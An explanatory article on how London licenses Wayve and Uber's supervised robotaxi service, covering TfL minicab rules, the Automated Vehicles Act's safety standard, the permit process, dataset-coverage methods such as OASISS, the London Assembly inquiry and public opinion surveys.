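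These licensing checks should identify a Mustang with worn brakes or a driver with a record of violence, but they could easily miss software that misjudges the gap between two buses, because the rules rely on the driver to prevent a collision.

Neither the companies nor TfL seems to have published what the inspectors examined, beyond the fact that the cars had cameras and radar. TfL may have read Wayve's safety documents or watched the cars in traffic, but nothing public suggests that it tested whether the software could drive alone, which the licence didn't require.

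TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards* reported that Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, had told the London Assembly that no autonomous vehicle could meet the private hire requirements. The rules require a driver, so a car with an empty driver's seat fails automatically. The August decision is compatible with this because the Mustang has a licensed driver at the wheel and is therefore a minicab, despite its unusual equipment.

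TfL limited the approval to 15 cars for a year. Ordinary minicab licences also last a year, so the cap on numbers is a better sign of TfL's caution than the time limit.

### The government's code for trials

The government also expects companies that test automated cars on British roads to follow its code of practice. Connick (2026) described the code in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the Department for Transport to the Assembly. The car must be roadworthy and insured, and someone with the right driving licence must be ready, able and willing to take control. The company should train that person, record data, and write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the trial is safe enough.

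A company that obeys ordinary traffic law needs no special permit to start these tests, although the London Assembly describes the government as giving permission for them. TfL (2025) noted that companies don't always need its permission either. The code isn't legally binding, but a court may consider whether a company followed it.

A company that wants to carry passengers during a trial must also meet the rules for passenger services, which is why Uber and Wayve needed the minicab licences. The code expects Wayve to have a safety case, but Wayve doesn't seem to have published one for the London cars. Such a case could rest partly on the presence of a safety driver. That argument may be sound for the present service, but it would not support a driverless one.

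### Who is responsible during a ride

The safety driver is legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*. If the software takes the car through a red light, the police can pursue the safety driver, who can't avoid a traffic charge just by pointing out that the software made the decision. An injured pedestrian might still have a claim against Uber or Wayve.

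This gives the driver a strong reason to take over early. Olivia Solon of Bloomberg, who rode in one of the cars on a wet morning in launch week, reported that the driver's hands still hovered over the wheel. The Next Web argues that the credibility of any future driverless application will depend on the record of interventions. But that record will partly reflect how much drivers fear losing their licences and livelihoods over one mistake.

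The driver's duty also means that the London cars don't drive themselves in the legal sense. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a guide for companies that want to run cars without safety drivers, counts a vehicle as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it.

Once Britain's new rules are fully in force, companies will take over the driver's responsibilities. The authorised self-driving entity will be responsible for how the vehicle drives. The operator will have duties such as keeping the vehicle roadworthy and responding to breakdowns, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. One company may be able to take both roles.

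### The safety standard in the Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains a "self-driving test" for deciding which vehicles can travel without anyone monitoring them. To pass, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

The Act requires the Transport Secretary to write a statement of safety principles to make "acceptably safe" more definite. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The government was consulting on the principles in June, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

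A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver in most crash statistics. It is also much harder to measure, because nobody records how far careful drivers go between crashes. If careful drivers injure people half as often as the average British driver, a fleet would need about 16 million injury-free miles to show that it matches them, compared with 8 million to show that it matches the average driver. At 100 miles per car per day, Wayve's 15 London cars would take about 30 years to drive 16 million miles. Officials will therefore have to judge the software mainly on other evidence.

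Even a fleet of safe cars can increase road injuries if it adds traffic. Suppose robotaxis injure people half as often per mile as ordinary cars do, but only 40 of every 100 miles they drive replace miles in ordinary cars. The other 60 replace bus rides and walks, or are driven with nobody on board. Every 100 robotaxi miles would then cause as many injuries as 50 ordinary car miles, but replace only 40 of them.

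The self-driving test was not yet in force in 2026. The government expects to bring in most of the Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply under a pilot scheme, which already requires software to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

### The route to a car without a driver

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in London has to satisfy two national agencies and Transport for London (TfL). The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) handles the car and its software, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles the passenger service. The company is expected to discuss its plans with both agencies before it applies.

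The application must describe the company, the cars, the service area and the *operational design domain*, which is the conditions in which the software is designed to drive. For a London service, that domain might be streets with speed limits up to 40 miles per hour, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Officials first check whether the application is complete and has enough evidence to proceed. They may ask for a demonstration of the car.

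The car then needs exemptions from rules written for human drivers. For example, regulations from 1986 forbid leaving a vehicle unattended on the road, which a driverless car breaks by design. The VCA can grant exemptions through a *vehicle special order*, but only after assessing the software. That assessment has three parts:

- Officials audit how the company develops, tests and monitors its software.
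- They examine the safety case and the evidence behind it.
- They run spot tests on roads, on a track and in simulation.

The spot tests can catch a bad system, but they can't establish a very low failure rate. If the car passed 200 out of 200 tests, officials could conclude from the rule of three only that it probably fails fewer than one in 67 tests of that kind. Most of the evidence will therefore come from the company, and officials need the audit to judge whether they can trust that evidence.

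If the car passes, the VCA issues the order and the Transport Secretary can add the car to the official list of self-driving vehicles.

The Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit covers the taxi service itself. Companies have been able to apply for one since 15 May 2026, and the DVSA can assess an application while the VCA is still examining the car. The DVSA looks at the company's finances and reputation, its plans for disabled passengers, and what it would do if a passenger fell ill or was attacked. It also inspects the operation on site and consults the police, other emergency services and road authorities.

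The DVSA can't issue the permit unless TfL consents. Wong's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance* says that a local authority has six weeks to respond and that silence counts as consent. Six weeks is a short time to assess a new kind of taxi service, particularly for an authority that hasn't published its criteria.

Pilot permits will last 12 to 18 months. The limit will later rise to five years, the same as for minicab operators, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. Permit holders must report collisions within 24 hours and record the miles their cars drive empty. If these figures become public, outsiders will learn far more about a driverless service than they can about the present one.

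Software updates could become a serious problem for Wayve. The VCA will decide case by case which changes a company must report before making them. Wayve updates its software monthly, so a pilot could involve 12 to 18 new versions. If the VCA examined each one thoroughly, Wayve might have to slow its releases. If it didn't, the cars could be running software quite different from the version the officials tested.

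### No applications by mid-October

No operator in London had completed the first stage of APS approval at the launch. That stage is probably the preliminary check, though the official guide doesn't number the stages. Wright (2026) reported on 15 October, in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, that Wayve, Waymo and the partnership between Lyft and Baidu had not yet submitted formal applications to the DVSA.

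Wayve's cars still carried licensed drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). No report of an application or a permit seems to have appeared since. The companies may well be in private talks with the agencies, because applicants to the scheme are expected to hold long discussions before applying.

Highways Magazine reported that when applications opened in May, Wayve said it was looking forward to launching a "supervised passenger service" that year. By then it had apparently accepted that the first service would have drivers. The lack of an application means that nobody can cite the assessment as evidence in the software's favour, but it doesn't show that the software would fail.

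### How to argue that a network is safe

A safety case starts with a broad claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. One smaller claim might be that the car gives way to people on zebra crossings. If programmers wrote the car's rules, they can show an inspector the instruction that stops it when someone is on a crossing. They still have to show that the car detects people reliably and that the brakes respond.

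Wayve's network contains no explicit instruction to give way to pedestrians at crossings, so the company would have to base its safety argument on how it trained and tested the network. It could list the ways crossings differ, such as lighting, weather, parked cars and the number of people waiting, and show that its recordings include them. It could then report how often the car gave way in each kind of test. Finally, it could show what would happen if the network failed, perhaps by demonstrating a separate braking system that uses radar.

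It is difficult to generalise from the crossings Wayve has tested to all the others. Suppose the car behaves well at 50 crossings. If it followed a written rule, engineers could explain why the 51st should be no different, provided the car detects the people there. With a network, they have to argue that the 51st crossing is similar enough to the other 50, and it may look similar to a person but differ in some detail that the network relies on.

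Engineers can reduce this risk with independent safety checks. They also need good evidence that the training and test data include the conditions the car will meet.

### OASISS and the missing rainy nights

The University of Warwick worked with Wayve to develop a dataset-testing method called OASISS (Operational Design Domain-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems). Warwick presented it to a United Nations working group on vehicle rules in 2025.

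The method has three steps. The first, *completeness*, is to check whether the data include every condition the car is likely to meet, even those it isn't designed for. The University of Warwick gives the example of a car that isn't meant to drive in snow but will operate in London, where it sometimes snows. Its data should still include snow, so that engineers can check that the car responds safely. The second, *representativeness*, is to compare how common each condition is in the data with how common it is on the road. The third is the *acceptability argument*, in which the developer explains why any remaining gaps don't make the car unsafe.

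The table shows an invented city and a dataset that a company might use there.

| Conditions | Share of driving in the city | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 60% | 55% |
| Dry night | 25% | 30% |
| Rainy day | 10% | 15% |
| Rainy night | 5% | 0% |

The dataset contains no rainy nights, when headlights glare off wet tarmac and people in dark coats are hardest to see. Engineers who check rain and darkness separately would miss this gap, because 15 percent of the data is rainy and 30 percent is from night, exactly as in the city. A fleet of 15 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would together average 75 miles a day on rainy nights.

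A single overall score can hide the gap too. MATT3R's *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, a post by a company that sells driving data, suggests a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ is a condition's share of driving in the city, $q_i$ is its share of the dataset and $m_i$ is the average of the two, the score is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

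A score of 0 means the two sets of shares are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. This dataset's score of 0.03 looks excellent even though rainy nights are missing from the data. Engineers would find that gap only by checking combinations of conditions, and MATT3R notes that OASISS calls for such checks.

Checking every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. Ten conditions that can each take four values produce more than a million combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 scenes could cover at most one percent of them. Somebody has to decide which combinations matter, and according to MATT3R, OASISS uses expert drivers to help decide.

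### What full coverage would not prove

Even a dataset with no gaps wouldn't show that the car drives well. If Wayve added 500 recordings of rainy nights, the network might still learn little from them, or learn the wrong thing. The University of Warwick overstated what OASISS can do when it announced that the framework would determine whether a system is safe enough to use on real roads. The framework can provide a reason to distrust a network, but driving tests are needed to establish how the network performs.

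Coverage also depends on which conditions are listed. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that people base such lists on their own understanding of what varies. If nobody thinks to list handcycles, a dataset without any can still be rated as complete. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) propose working out the conditions from data that a company has already collected. This could reveal conditions the experts forgot, but only if the cameras recorded them.

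A representative dataset may also contain too few of the most dangerous scenes. If a child runs out from behind a bus in one of every 100,000 scenes, a representative set of 10,000 scenes has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. A developer needs many more of these scenes than ordinary driving provides, even though adding them makes the dataset less representative.

Four people from Warwick and Eric Barbier of Wayve introduced OASISS. Wayve's involvement is useful because outsiders rarely know how a company organises its data. But Wayve has an interest in a method that its own data can pass, and the third step lets developers argue that gaps in their data are harmless. A regulator would need to check that argument for itself. Neither Wayve nor Warwick appears to have published OASISS results for the data behind the London cars.

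### The London Assembly's inquiry

The Assembly's Transport Committee spent much of 2026 examining whether London should allow driverless taxis. It heard from operators, taxi and minicab representatives, TfL, the government and independent experts, and published its report in October.

In a London Assembly statement in August, Caroline Russell, the committee's chair, said Uber and Wayve had been clear from the start that they would begin with a licensed driver in each car. She said the committee would not expect TfL to consent to driverless operation yet, because questions about passenger safeguarding remained unanswered.

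TfL's evidence was mainly about how little control it would have. Christina Calderato, its director of strategy, told the committee that TfL couldn't attach conditions to a permit it didn't issue. According to Wright, she also said TfL would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". Wong, however, wrote that local authorities may impose conditions when they consent. For example, TfL could presumably refuse consent unless a company agreed to run no more than 100 cars, but it is unclear who would enforce that limit if the company later ran 200.

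The government has defended national control. Connick wrote that it allows the same safety standards everywhere and keeps the expertise in one place. Driverless cars also blur the old licensing categories, because a hire car that drives itself to the customer is hard to tell from a minicab.

The independent experts disagreed about what the committee should ask. Siddartha Khastgir, who presented OASISS to the United Nations group, said nobody should simply arrive in London and deploy the technology. When the Uber service opened, he welcomed its gradual, supervised approach in the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026). Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy at TfL, worried that constantly asking whether the cars are safe distracts from "whether they are useful". GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis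 worse* reported that he pointed to an alternative in Oslo, where self-driving vehicles connect suburbs to public transport.

The committee concluded that it had not heard enough evidence to persuade it that London should welcome the services. It was not convinced by the companies' plans for passengers who are assaulted or have a medical emergency. It also noted that the vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible, and that without a driver nobody would be there to help older or disabled people get in. It recommended that the government let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes.

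These concerns are reasonable, but they are weak evidence of how well Wayve's software drives. The committee did not test any cars, and several of its concerns would apply even to software that never crashed. Most of the concerns also matter much less while Wayve's cars have drivers, because a driver can call an ambulance or help someone with a suitcase.

BusinessLDN (2026), which represents companies in the capital, gave less cautious evidence, urging London to become a world leader in autonomous transport. On 3 December the London Assembly asked the mayor and TfL to study uses of autonomous vehicle technology led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

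### What Londoners think

The committee also commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,053 adults in London, conducted between 12 and 19 June 2026. YouGov weighted the answers to represent all adults in the city. According to the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026), 42 percent opposed "the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London" and 29 percent supported it. The other 29 percent presumably had no view or didn't lean either way. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so opponents clearly outnumbered supporters.

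The most common worries were how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48 percent), road danger (41 percent) and technical failure (39 percent). Only 17 percent trusted the companies a great deal or a fair amount with personal data.

The phrase "autonomous passenger vehicles" could describe either Waymo's cars with no one in the driver's seat or Wayve's supervised cars. The survey also took place more than two months before the Uber service opened. Some people who opposed the idea in June might accept a car with a licensed driver ready to take over, so the result is better evidence of attitudes to driverless taxis than of attitudes to Uber's current service.

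Uber's 140,000 sign-ups are weak evidence of public enthusiasm because they come only from people who use Uber's app, signing up is free, and the count excludes anyone who disliked the idea. The total equals about 1.5 percent of London's population. In the YouGov survey, 29 percent of adults said they were likely to use autonomous vehicles if available, so Uber could have found 140,000 willing customers even though more Londoners opposed the vehicles than supported them.

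Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. The London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* cites another survey, by the car data company HPI, in which 79 percent of Londoners said they would not trust a driverless car or feel comfortable in one, and the other 21 percent said they would. The two figures add up to 100, so the survey seems to have left no room for undecided people. Someone can also be unwilling to ride in a driverless car without wanting the city to ban such cars.

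Opinion may change as more people try the cars. Khastgir says experiments at Warwick show that first-hand experience is the most effective way to build trust. But passengers in Wayve's cars know that somebody can take the wheel, and they may feel differently when the driver's seat is empty.
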